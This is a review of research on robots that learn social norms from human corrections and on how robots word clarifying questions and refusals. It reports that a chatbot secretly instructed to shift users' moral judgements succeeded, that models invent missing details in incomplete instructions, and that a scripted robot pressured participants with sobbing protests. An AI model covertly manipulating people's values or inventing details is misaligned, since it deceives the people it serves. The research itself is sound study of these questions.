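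Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that expressed a norm or said how often people do something, and 135 that did neither. It recognised all the sentences in the first group and wrongly found a norm in four of the second. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The researchers wrote some of the sentences themselves and simplified others from books and websites, so the scores show that the program handles the patterns it was built for, which people correcting a robot in a hurry will not always use.

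### Collecting norms before the lessons start

A robot that began with no norms would need an enormous number of lessons. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) propose giving the robot a starting set of norms gathered from people and letting other people correct that set.

To test gathering norms from people, researchers showed 80 online participants four pictures each, from a set of eight scenes that included a library, a restaurant and a cave. Participants had up to a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other half of the study, "not allowed to do here". The researchers then took the ten most common answers of each kind for each scene, which gave 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions. Seventy of the prescriptions appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the prohibitions.

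In a second study, 100 people judged whether actions were prescribed or prohibited in a scene. They almost unanimously recognised the prescriptions that the first group had listed for that scene, but recognised prohibitions less reliably and more slowly. Malle and Rosen's team infer that people will tend to teach a robot what to do more than what not to do. This is a problem because prohibitions are also harder for a robot to learn by watching.

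The participants described how people behave in these places, but a hospital might want a robot to behave differently. For a robot that assists nurses, the researchers would also consult training materials and hospital manuals, and interview the people involved.

The robot would receive these corrections in a Norm Learning Game, played in text or virtual reality. It gets a task, such as taking medication to a patient's room, and proposes a plan. People from the place where it will work then tell it what is wrong. They can correct the context ("No, we aren't in the patient room"), add a norm ("Here, you also have to..."), or change a norm's strength ("It's more important to..."). Since nothing is at stake, the robot can propose things it should never do, which gives its teachers a reason to mention prohibitions they would otherwise forget.

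The game handles exceptions by dividing contexts more finely. The robot may start with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room, then learn to answer when the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it delivers medication. The later norms seem to contradict the first, but the robot can store each under its own variant of the context. The shopping robot could not store exceptions this way, because "you may" could only delete a prohibition.

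Malle and colleagues collected the norms and designed the game, but they did not use a robot and left a full test for later. Their 2020 paper is good evidence of which norms people can list when asked, but it provides no evidence that a robot improves when people correct it.

### "No Baxter, that's mine!"

A physical robot had learned norms from spoken corrections the year before. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) programmed a two-armed Baxter robot to clear objects from a table. In a video demonstration, the robot is about to throw away a red object when a user says, "No Baxter, that's mine!"

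The program infers from this sentence that the object belongs to the speaker, and that the robot must not throw away that object or the speaker's things in general. The program then guesses which other objects belong to the speaker, using their position, their colour and who touched them last. Baxter finished clearing the table and left the other red objects alone.

To decide how far a rule extends, Tan and colleagues rely on Grice's assumption that speakers are cooperating. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it", because people leave out conditions that seem obvious. But they almost never mean "don't touch anybody's stuff". So the program narrows a stated rule to fit examples of what people have allowed, but does not widen it. The program can also work out a general rule from examples alone. After people had forbidden Baxter to pick up several owned objects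 and let it pick up an unowned one, it refused to pick up another owned object.

Some corrections have more than one explanation. Suppose the robot knows not to throw away things that belong to someone, and a person stops it from throwing away an object that it thought had no owner. Either the object has an owner, or there is a rule the robot hasn't learned. If the robot's current rules conflict with more than 10% of what people have told it, it looks for a new rule. Otherwise, it concludes that somebody owns the object. Tan and colleagues chose this shortcut because they had no principled way to say in advance how likely each possible rule was. Asking the person would often reveal which explanation is right.

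In a simulation with 20 blocks, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. The robot that made fewer mistakes had been given permissions and prohibitions for single blocks and told who owned them, but nobody had stated a general rule. The evidence that Baxter can learn a norm from one spoken sentence comes from the video.

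*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot mixed instructions with evaluations of what it had just done. Their choice between the two depended on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. A robot that learns only from stated rules would therefore miss some of what people teach it.

### Corrections in 2026

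Several projects from 2026 address parts of this problem, but they use written preferences, facts and household rules instead of norms taught aloud. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections for a robot arm that had to learn, for example, to avoid electronics when carrying coffee. A single correction could fix the arm's behaviour immediately but leave a misunderstanding that appeared only when the surroundings changed. After a series of corrections, the system had learned what the user wanted. The experimenters had set the preference for each task in advance, so the system never had to deal with teachers who wanted different things.

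The software agent in *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treats a person's correction as a hypothesis until the agent's observations or a deliberate check confirm or contradict it. This works well for facts and procedures. If someone says the mug is in the cupboard, the agent can look. But a robot cannot always tell by looking around a library whether talking is allowed, since visitors may be quiet because they are reading. It might find a sign, but otherwise it would have to ask other people, who might be wrong too.

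It is also hard to tell whether a robot has learned a norm from being told it. A robot built on a language model probably associates libraries with silence already, so if it keeps quiet in one after being told to, the instruction may have made no difference. *LUDIUS* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, addresses this by reversing the household rules in 11 episodes and checking whether models that succeeded under the original rules still succeed. A model that had been relying on custom should fail. The same check would suit a robot that learns from speech, because the most important instructions are often those that differ from what it would have done anyway.

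### Whose word counts

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Bertram Malle's answer to whose norms a robot should learn was "obviously, the norms of its community", just as for a newborn child. That leaves open who represents the community when its members disagree.

Olson and Forbus give an example with five sources. A bus driver says, "You may eat on the bus." Two friends say not to, a stranger says you *should*, and a sign says you can. The program gives each statement a weight of 0.9 and ends up split between "optional" and "impermissible", at about 0.47 each. Most people would go by the driver and the sign.

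Equal weights also favor people who repeat themselves, because the program counts every statement as new evidence. If the driver forbids eating once and a hungry passenger says twice that it is fine, the support for "optional" is about 0.91. The program accepts anything from 0.9 upwards, so it would conclude that eating is optional.

Sarathy and colleagues' method can give sources different weights. Suppose the robot gives the librarian's answer a weight of 0.5 and the visitor's 0.2. After the visitor says yes and the librarian says no, the interval for "speaking is permitted" is [0.10, 0.50] instead of [0.16, 0.80]. Someone has to choose the weights, and in the paper's test all sources had equal weight.

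Giving the librarian's word more weight treats the librarian only as a better-informed witness. If a community's norm is what its members follow and expect of each other, nobody can create one by announcing it, and each speaker only provides evidence of it. But a librarian can also make a rule for the reading room, and the owner of a mug can decide who may touch it. In those cases the robot shouldn't average their word with a visitor's. It needs to know who is entitled to decide on each matter, because a librarian who can make rules for the room still has no say over a visitor's mug.

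Baxter lets owners decide about their own things, but it accepts claims of ownership too easily. In the demonstration, a second user tells it to throw away an object that it believes belongs to the first. It refuses and apologises. The second user then claims to be the sole owner, and Baxter throws the object away. A robot in a shared office would need to ask the first user, or at least put the object somewhere safe until it could.

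Some teachers will be malicious. Malle, Bello and Scheutz mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse. They recommend starting a robot with legal, moral and social norms its designers choose, letting it learn more from people, and trusting the community to make up for its worst teachers. That trust seems reasonable in a hospital ward, where many people would notice and correct a bad lesson, but a robot that spends its days alone with one person has no one else to correct it.

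When honest teachers give conflicting instructions, the robot should first find out whether they are talking about the same situation. The visitor may have meant the front desk and the librarian the reading room, in which case both are right and the robot has learned two norms. If they do disagree, and one of them is entitled to decide, the robot should follow that person. Otherwise it can ask, and meanwhile do whatever would be easier to correct if it turned out to be wrong. In a library that usually means keeping quiet, except when the robot needs to warn someone of an emergency such as a fire. Malle and Rosen's team also want the robot to review all its teachers' feedback between lessons and point out inconsistencies, which might lead the teachers to discuss their own norms.

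To do that, the robot has to remember who said what. If it kept only the interval [0.16, 0.80], it could report that it was unsure, but not that a visitor had said yes and a librarian had said no. Olson and Forbus's program keeps each statement as separate evidence, along with its speaker. A robot with such a record could tell the librarian, "A visitor told me I could talk here," and the librarian could explain that the visitor was wrong, or had meant the front desk.

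## A clarifying question that sounds like consent

A robot that asks when it is unsure will usually make fewer mistakes than one that guesses, but its question can falsely suggest that it is willing to do what it was asked. In an example from Jackson and Williams, a person says to a robot, "I'd like you to punch the student." Two students fit the description, so the robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" The person chooses Alice, and the robot replies that it cannot punch Alice because that is forbidden.

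The robot was never going to punch anyone, but until its last reply it sounds willing to punch whichever student the person names. Its refusal then mentions only Alice, and since the robot has just offered Bob as the alternative, a listener could reasonably conclude that punching Bob is still an option.

The robot's question is a clarification request, a question asked to find out which of several possible meanings a speaker intended. Jackson and Williams use two of Grice's maxims, the rules he thought cooperative speakers follow, to explain what the question implies. The maxim of relation is to say only what is relevant at that point in the conversation. The maxim of quantity is to provide as much information as the conversation needs and no more. They also apply both maxims to requests for information.

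If the robot would refuse to punch either student, it doesn't need the answer to its question. A listener who assumes that the robot is cooperating will therefore assume that it does need the answer, and infer that it would punch at least one of the students. People draw the same inference about each other. If someone told a waiter to spit in a customer's soup and the waiter asked, "The tomato or the leek?", most people would take the question as agreement.

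### Why the robot asks too early

The fault arises because DIARC checks for forbidden actions only after working out which object or person the speaker means. If two candidates fit equally well, the older version of the software asks which one the speaker means before running the check. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, point out that at this stage "there is no action under consideration" for the system, so a component for ethical reasoning would have nothing to examine. Designers chose this order for efficiency, and it did no harm when the requests were innocuous, such as asking for a red or blue mug.

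Williams and colleagues also describe the problem using an idea from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who speaks implicitly claims to be truthful about their intentions. Asking "Do you mean the red mug or the blue mug?" is truthful only if the robot intends to fetch one of them. But the robot asks only so that it can finish interpreting the person's sentence, which it does before forming any intention.

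Giving the robot more prohibitions would not help, because in the example with the students it already had the right one but applied it too late.

### What people concluded from the question

Williams and colleagues asked 47 people to imagine that a robot with some basic ethical training was in front of two computers, both important laboratory equipment. Participants answered three questions about destroying one of the computers, on scales from 1 to 7. They then imagined telling the robot, "Destroy the computer", and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Afterward, they answered the same questions again.

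| Statement | Average before | Average after | Bayes factor for an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be permissible for the robot to destroy a computer | 2.38 | 3.83 | 1069 |
| The robot would believe this to be permissible | 3.13 | 4.62 | 1319 |
| The robot would comply if asked | 4.15 | 5.17 | 1099 |

Participants' own judgments ended up just on the impermissible side of the midpoint of 4. Before the robot said anything, their expectation that it would comply was slightly above the midpoint, so its clarifying question strengthened a suspicion that some of them already had.

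Everyone in this study read the same exchange, and people who answer a question twice within about four minutes may assume that whatever came in between is meant to change their answer. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, therefore added a control group. Of 60 new participants, 31 read the exchange about destroying a computer, and 29 read one in which the robot was told to *inspect* a computer and asked which one. Ratings rose more in the first group, with a Bayes factor of 106.8 for participants' own judgments and 9397.6 for what they thought the robot believed. The change was therefore not due to clarification requests in general.

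The next study, *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019), used videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Fifty-eight people first watched Pepper tell someone that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on one of the computers, which established that the computers mattered. Half then saw a person ask Pepper to knock over "the computer", and the other half saw a person ask it to inspect "the computer". Both times Pepper asked which one. The two groups differed by about one standard deviation both in their own judgments (Bayes factor 309.6) and in the judgments they attributed to the robot (Bayes factor 331.1). This is a large effect, though the data were compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

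Jackson and Williams also compared the video results with those of an earlier text study. The video data were 2103.5 times as probable assuming an effect on people's own judgments of about the size found in the text study as they were assuming no effect. Participants in the text study had imagined giving the order themselves, while those in the video study watched someone else give it, yet both groups seemed to react alike. If so, a robot's question could affect bystanders as well as the person it is talking to.

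Participants' experience with robots made no noticeable difference, but only six of the 58 rated theirs at 4 or above on a seven-point scale. It is unclear whether people who know such questions are automatic would still take them as a sign of willingness.

### Checking every reading first

Jackson and Williams solve this by making the robot check each possible meaning of an order before it speaks. Their algorithm, which they added to DIARC, works as follows.

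1. It starts with a list of readings, one for each object the speaker might mean. For "Get the vase", in a scene with a plastic vase and a fragile one, there are two.
2. For each reading, it makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows about the world and looks for a series of actions that would carry out the order. It checks that none of them is forbidden or leads to a forbidden state, and that the conditions for each action hold. It assumes that the actions themselves will succeed, so it would not foresee the robot falling over.
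3. It puts the readings that pass on one list and those that fail on another, along with the reasons for failure.
4. It chooses a reply according to how many readings passed. If none did, the robot gives the reasons and waits. If exactly one did, the robot says that it assumes the speaker meant that one, and starts. If several did, it asks the speaker to choose among those and leaves out the rest.

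The scene with the mug also contains a red notebook and a green one. When a person says, "Get the notebook", both readings are acceptable, so the robot asks which notebook the person wants. "Destroy the notebook" has no acceptable reading, because destroying anything is forbidden. The old software would have asked which notebook to destroy. The new version answers, "I cannot destroy the green notebook because destroy is forbidden action", and gives the same reason for the red one.

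When a person tells the robot to "get the vase," the only acceptable reading is the plastic vase, because the robot must never get the fragile one. The robot says, "I am assuming you want me to get the plastic vase," adds that getting the fragile one would require a forbidden state, and goes to fetch the plastic one.

In this last reply, the robot gives the speaker the benefit of the doubt. Some people will not deserve it, and Jackson and Williams mention that children have been seen abusing robots. But a wrong guess about the speaker's motives cannot make the robot do something forbidden, because it has already checked the action. It could still fetch the wrong object, for example if the person meant a third vase that the robot couldn't see. Jackson and Williams considered having the robot ask for confirmation first, but decided that this would slow down people who meant no harm. They would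 still consider it where a mistake could be serious, such as when fetching medicine. Assuming that the speaker meant the acceptable request is also less convincing when there are dozens of forbidden readings and only one acceptable one.

Some orders have too many possible meanings to check. In a cluttered building, "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands. Jackson and Williams suggest, as one option, that the robot say which words it did not understand, which requires no simulation. But if a robot told to punch the student answers that it does not know who "the student" is, it again sounds as though that is the only thing stopping it. When a ban covers an action whatever its object, the robot could avoid giving this impression by checking only the verb.

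The algorithm also deals only with uncertainty about which thing or person the speaker means. It does not address whether "Can you punch Shaun?" is a question about the robot's strength or a request to punch him, or whether a speech recogniser has confused "brake" with "break". Jackson and Williams note that the same method would work in these cases if the earlier components passed on several interpretations instead of only the best one.

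A refusal can have a similar unwanted implication. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues imagine someone asking Pepper to bring them a colleague's backpack so they can break into the laptop inside. If Pepper says only that its arms are too weak, its answer suggests that a stronger robot would have helped. Jackson and Williams's algorithm puts forbidden and impossible readings on the same list, so it avoids this implication only if the reasons it records include the prohibition.

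### The cash-box experiment

Jackson and Williams made the two cash-box videos to evaluate this algorithm. In both, Pepper has just told a man that he is the first to arrive at the office, and he says he deserves a bonus for working alone. With the old software, Pepper replies by asking which box he means, while with the new algorithm it refuses because stealing is forbidden, and says so. The 80 participants rated the robot and its reply in four ways.

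| What participants rated | Predicted effect of the refusal | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent the robot seemed | Higher | 797.6 |
| How appropriate its reply was | Higher | 7691.4 |
| Whether it would be permissible for the robot to comply | Lower | 18.7 |
| Whether the robot would believe it permissible to comply | Lower | 12924.4 |

The largest number is the least surprising, because participants who saw the refusal had just heard the robot call stealing forbidden and so had good reason to think it considered stealing impermissible. The evidence about people's own judgments is much weaker, but it matters more for the claim that a robot's words can affect human morality.

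The video with the question also stops before the exchange would normally end. With the old software, the man would choose a box and the robot would then refuse to steal it. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this but doubt that the extra lines would remove the difference, because refusing to steal one box does not rule out stealing the other. They add that with their method the robot would at least refuse sooner. The earlier studies also stopped at the question, so no participant in the four experiments saw a complete exchange like the one about Alice and Bob. Adding the two missing lines to the video would show how much of the misunderstanding remains after the robot refuses.

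### Does the question weaken a norm?

Jackson and Williams conclude that their approach "successfully reinforced" the norm against stealing, or at least avoided weakening it. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it compared two replies without a neutral baseline. Suppose people who heard no reply would rate the theft's permissibility at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. The two groups would differ by 10 points if the question raised the rating to 30 and the refusal left it at 20, or if the question left it at 20 and the refusal lowered it to 10.

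The earlier studies did measure people's judgments beforehand, and those judgments became more permissive. But their control groups saw both a harmless order and a harmless question. Someone who calmly asks a robot to knock over a computer gives onlookers a reason to think the computer is no longer needed, whatever the robot says next. Jackson and Williams list the person's request as a possible cause of the change, along with repeated exposure to the idea of knocking over a computer.

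The man makes the same request in both cash-box videos, so the request can't be the whole explanation. Even so, all the results could be explained if a bad request makes people more permissive, a refusal undoes this, and the clarifying question has no effect of its own. Researchers could test this by showing a third group a video that ends before the robot answers. So far, there is good evidence that a robot's reply affects what people say is permissible, but weaker evidence that a clarifying question does so by itself.

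It is also unclear what the participants changed their minds about. Jackson and Williams suggest that participants may have inferred that the robot knew the computers were unimportant, or that its maker had a good reason for letting it knock them over. Someone who drew either conclusion could still believe just as firmly that it is wrong to destroy valuable equipment. Jackson and Williams also asked only whether the act would be permissible for the robot, not whether participants or their colleagues could do the same. They limit their claim to norms "within the current context", which is closer to what they measured than the title of their 2019 paper.

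Participants were recruited online and gave all their ratings immediately after the exchange, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone later behaved differently. Jackson's dissertation, *Agency and Influence* (2022), reprints the two controlled studies and the cash-box experiment without adding a live version. The four experiments come from one laboratory, at the Colorado School of Mines, and no other group appears to have repeated them. Later papers, including Hanson's, nevertheless cite the weakening of norms as something the research has shown.

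Research on chatbots makes a lasting effect more plausible. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and were at 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the other cases did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the attempt to influence them.

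The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings also tend to drift there when people answer again, which could explain the shift, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants likewise moved towards the moral outlook that researchers had given a language model, whether it emphasised duties or consequences. But the models in these conversations were built to promote a view, whereas a robot asking "left or right?" makes no argument. The chatbot study is most useful here as a model for the robot experiment that is still missing, because it collected ratings beforehand, included a neutral conversation for comparison and followed up two weeks later.

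### When a language model does the asking

Robots that use language models can have the same problem if their designers make them resolve ambiguity first. *CLARA* (2023) describes a system that uses a language model to separate ambiguous commands from infeasible ones, and asks the user to clarify the ambiguous ones. This works well in the paper's example of picking up coloured blocks. The system would presumably also treat an order to punch one of two students as ambiguous, unless the model classified punching as something the robot could not do.

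Many language models have the opposite habit. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites two tests. In one, ten models consistently tended to ask too little, and this got worse as conversations went on. In the other, models given incomplete instructions tended to invent the missing details. A robot with this habit would be less likely to ask a question that suggests it is willing to do harm. But it might pick a vase without asking, and if its moral check failed, there would be no question to warn anyone before it acted.

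Some designers now give chat models an instruction that resembles Jackson and Williams's solution. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tests one that tells the model to ask a single question if a request is ambiguous in a way that affects safety, but to refuse clearly harmful requests "without asking for unnecessary clarification". DIARC's algorithm enforces that order in code, whereas a language model has to follow it and also recognise the harm. As the paper's title indicates, such instructions affect how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

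In the case of the two vases, the robot also has to use a norm to work out what the speaker meant. *Where Norms and References Collide*, by Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, presents test situations that check whether language models can do this and identify the right object. Nobody appears to have tested whether a clarifying question from a language-model robot changes what people think is permissible, although such a robot could phrase the question in many more ways than "Alice or Bob?" It might ask, "Do you really want me to hurt someone?", which does not suggest that the robot is about to agree. Jackson and Williams proposed studying questions of this kind in 2018.

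## Robots that refuse an order

A robot that refuses an order has to choose what reason to give and how bluntly to give it. The reason affects what the person can do next. For example, the person can teach the robot if it says it does not know how to water the plants, or ask a colleague if it says the plants belong to that colleague.

### Five conditions for accepting an order

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) proposed that a robot should accept a directive only if five conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to an order to fetch a mug and shows the kind of refusal that might follow if a given condition isn't met.

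| Condition | What the robot checks | Possible refusal | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does it know how to do this? | "I don't know how to fetch things." | Teach it |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to, now and normally? | "My arm does not reach that far." | Move the mug closer |
| Goal priority and timing | Can it do this right now? | "I am delivering someone's medicine." | Wait, or say why the mug is urgent |
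| Social role and obligation | Does its role oblige it to do this? | "I only fetch things for staff." | Ask a member of staff |
| Normative permissibility | Would this violate a norm? | "That mug belongs to someone else." | Get the owner's permission |

In their review of this research, *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) expect little argument about the first three conditions, since nobody wants a teammate that attempts things it cannot do. The last two are more contentious because they let a robot put other considerations above the speaker's wishes. They defend the condition about social roles with examples of robots that obey too readily. A stranger in the street says "Please follow me", and the robot goes along. A care-home resident asks for help in their room, and the robot leaves the common area where it was supposed to stay. A contractor asks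 for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips one off the neighbour's fence.

Only the stranger clearly deserves an outright refusal. The resident might be ill, so a robot that had to stay where it was should at least call someone. The contractor has not asked for anything wrong, and a robot that understood property would look for a plank that belonged to the job.

Briggs and Scheutz built a version of these checks into DIARC, the software architecture of the robot that refused to destroy a mug. Once the software has recognised an order, it takes the following steps.

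1. It looks for a script or plan that would achieve what the speaker wants. If there is none, the robot says, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that."
2. It works out from the robot's role and norms whether to adopt the speaker's wish as a goal. If the answer is no, it looks up the facts responsible and puts them into the refusal.
3. It checks whether the robot's attempt at the task has failed. If so, the robot gives the recorded reason, or says "Sorry, I cannot do that" if there is no record of one.
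4. If nothing has gone wrong, the robot says "Okay."

The second step uses this rule:

`obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)`

Here α is the robot and φ is what the speaker wants to bring about. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. Obligations come from roles. The robot is obliged to achieve what a supervisor wants, except for certain goals that only an administrator can order. In this version, the only permission to leave something undone is that anyone may decline to do something that might harm an agent, including the robot itself.

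When an order fails more than one condition, the robot gives the reason for the first failure it finds. A robot with no plan for picking locks, told to open a colleague's office, would stop at the first check and say it does not know how. Like Pepper's excuse about its weak arms, that answer leaves out the moral objection. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, recommend giving the moral reason alongside the inability, or instead of it.

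### How a person's answer can change the outcome

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their system with a NAO robot standing at the edge of a surface. The robot sits down and stands up when told to. When the person tells it to walk forward, it replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeats the order, and the robot objects, "But, it is unsafe." When the person says, "I will catch you," the robot replies, "Okay," and walks forward the next time it is told to.

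The two refusals of the same order come from different checks. At first the robot has no information about the edge, so it accepts the goal and starts the task. The walking script turns on the robot's sonar, which detects no surface ahead, and the attempt fails. This gives the robot its first reason for refusing and adds a new fact to its memory. When the person repeats the order, the software infers from this fact that walking forward might harm the robot, and rejects the goal without trying it. The rule behind that inference allows exceptions, and the promise to catch the robot is one.

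Because the robot mentioned the missing support, the person knew what to offer. If it had said only "Sorry, I cannot do that", the person would have had to guess why, and might have repeated the order or concluded that the robot's legs were broken.

The robot also accepts the person's promise to catch it, though no published rule makes it check whether the person is close enough to do so. That may be acceptable when the speaker owns the robot and nothing else is at risk. If walking forward could knock somebody down a flight of stairs, the speaker's promise should not be enough, and the designers would have to decide whose assurance could lift the ban.

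Briggs and Scheutz presented the demonstration as a proof of concept. They had hand-coded the procedure for finding the reason, and they had not yet tested the system on people who did not know what it would say. They planned a live test using a task from their earlier experiments, in which people order a robot to knock down towers of drink cans.

### Protesting on behalf of a tower

The can-tower experiments test whether people give up an order when a robot objects to it. In Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz's *When Robots Object*, participants believed they were testing how well a robot understood speech. On entering the room, each participant saw a NAO robot place the last can on a red tower and express pride in its work. A yellow tower and a blue one were already standing. Participants were told to make the robot knock down at least one tower, and preferably more. Before the task began, the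 robot asked them to be careful around its tower.

The robot knocked down the yellow and blue towers without objecting. When told to knock down the red one, it responded differently depending on how many times it had heard the order.

1. The first time, it said, "But I just built the red tower."
2. The second time, it said, "Please, I worked really hard on it."
3. The third time, it said, "Please, no", knelt with its head in its hands and made sobbing noises.
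4. The fourth time, it shuffled to the tower with its head down and knocked it over, sobbing before and after.

The robot was therefore protesting rather than refusing, since anyone who persisted got their way.

An experimenter hidden outside the room listened to the participant and controlled the robot, following a script. As acknowledged in the 2021 review, the robots in these experiments did no moral reasoning. The results are evidence about how people react to a robot's protest, not about whether a robot could tell when to protest.

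In the first experiment (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014), about half of the people who met a protesting robot left the red tower standing. When the robot did not protest, everyone had it knock the tower down. In later experiments, the robot receiving the orders was sometimes not the one that had built the tower. Later experiments also replaced the humanoid NAO with a Create, a robot made from the base of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. People still gave up on the order in both cases. According to the review, between a third and a half of participants typically stopped before the robot ran out of objections.

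*When Robots Object* compared speech with writing. In the written version, the robot's words appeared on a laptop after a beep, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. The researchers discarded 11 sessions because of technical faults, which left 42 students, 21 in each group. Eight gave up when the robot spoke and 11 when it wrote, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .536).

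The paper concludes from a Bayesian analysis that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, but more people gave up in the written version (52%) than in the spoken one (38%). The study is too small to show which medium works better, though it does count against the idea that people give way only because they hear a voice.

The robot gave a reason and displayed distress in the same protest, so it is hard to tell which persuaded people. The researchers asked those who had spared a tower why. Of the six who answered in the spoken group, four mentioned the emotional display. In the written group, ten of eleven mentioned the robot's reluctance and one mentioned its crying posture. A robot that stated its objection calmly might have persuaded fewer people, at least when speaking aloud.

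Participants also lost little by giving up. They needed only one tower to complete the task, and nearly everyone who heard the protest while other towers were still standing sent the robot to one of those instead. An owner who urgently wanted something done might be less willing to give up.

### How harsh should a refusal be?

A robot can offend people even when it refuses an order calmly. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explained politeness in terms of face, the public self-image that people want to preserve. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act freely. An utterance's face threat is how much it damages either. Refusing an order on moral grounds threatens both, because it expresses disapproval of what the person wanted and makes it harder for them to get it.

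Jackson, Wen and Williams predicted that the best refusal has a face threat proportional to the seriousness of the request. A robot that refuses too harshly seems rude, and one that refuses too mildly may seem to tolerate what it refuses to do.

To test this, they made videos in which Pepper, the humanoid robot from the cash-box experiment, teaches two students the board game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other then asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper responds to the wallet request with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"), and to the hint request with a similar question or rebuke.

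Fifty-eight people watched all four combinations, in varying order. They rated the harshness of each reply on a scale from 0 (not harsh enough) to 100 (too harsh), with 50 as the ideal. They also rated how likeable the robot was, and the researchers compared these ratings with ratings from before the request. Each number in the table is the Bayes factor for the result beside it.

| Request | Reply | Harshness | Likeability |
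|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Mild question | About right (1.43) | No clear change |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh (88,850) | Fell (96.4) |
| Wallet | Mild question | Not harsh enough (2.65) | No clear change |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right (2.96) | No clear change |

The harshness ratings follow the predicted pattern, but only one of the four results has strong evidence. People objected to a robot that scolded someone for wanting a hint in a board game. There is only weak evidence that they wanted more than a mild question about the wallet.

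The prediction was less accurate for likeability. It implied that the robot would be most likeable when its reply matched the request, but answering the wallet request too mildly did not measurably make it less likeable. There was reasonable evidence that the choice of reply affected likeability (a Bayes factor of 9.45) but almost none that the request did (1.13). People may simply dislike hearing a robot tell someone off. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot that is unsure how serious a request is should choose the milder reply.

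The ratings of politeness were hard to interpret because participants had found Pepper too polite before it refused anything, at 59.8 on a scale where 50 was ideal. Rebuking the student who wanted a hint was a mismatched reply, but it made Pepper seem less polite and so brought the rating close to the ideal. The mild question about the wallet raised the rating to 66.6, further from the ideal, as predicted. The ratings of directness did not support the hypothesis.

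Jackson and colleagues also expected the rebuke to make people judge the request less permissible, but found no such effect. Neither reply suggested that the robot might comply, whereas the clarifying questions in their other experiments did. If that is why the wording made no difference, a robot can refuse mildly without weakening a norm, provided that people recognise the refusal. The mild question carries some risk because it is not an explicit refusal. The student could answer, "Yes, I'm sure", and Pepper would then have to refuse more plainly.

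The experiment used only two requests and two styles of reply, and participants watched the robot reply to someone else. The replies also differed in more than face threat, since only the rebuke called the request wrong. A test in which both replies said "it's wrong" and only the politeness varied would show more clearly what people were reacting to.

Even a robot that judged the seriousness of a request correctly could blame the wrong person. The student might have mistaken the wallet for her own, in which case a rebuke would be unfair, while a mild question would prompt her to look again. Briggs and colleagues argue in their review that a robot should make four estimates before wording a refusal:

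- how much blame it would deserve for complying
- how much the speaker deserves for asking
- how much of that blame the robot is in a position to express
- how much blame it will get for refusing

A robot can refuse an order by saying "I would be a bad robot if I did that" or by telling the speaker, "You're a bad person for asking me to do that!" Both are refusals, but only the second condemns the speaker. A robot with little standing in a group may lose more of it by rebuking a superior, and may fail to change anyone's mind. Rebukes also raise wider questions when people have done something wrong themselves instead of asking a robot to do it.

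### The refusal that chatbot users like best

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, examined chatbots' refusals from the requester's point of view. In it, 480 people each put eight questions to chatbots and rated the replies, giving 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded innocent, and each came with a motive for participants to imagine. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to turn against a group of people. The researchers generated the questions and motives with the language model GPT-4o, and human annotators checked the motives.

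The chatbots gave one of five kinds of reply, all generated in advance. One was a full answer, and the researchers counted the other four as refusals. A direct refusal said no without elaborating. An explained refusal gave a reason. A redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance sounded cooperative and never said no, but gave only information too general to act on.

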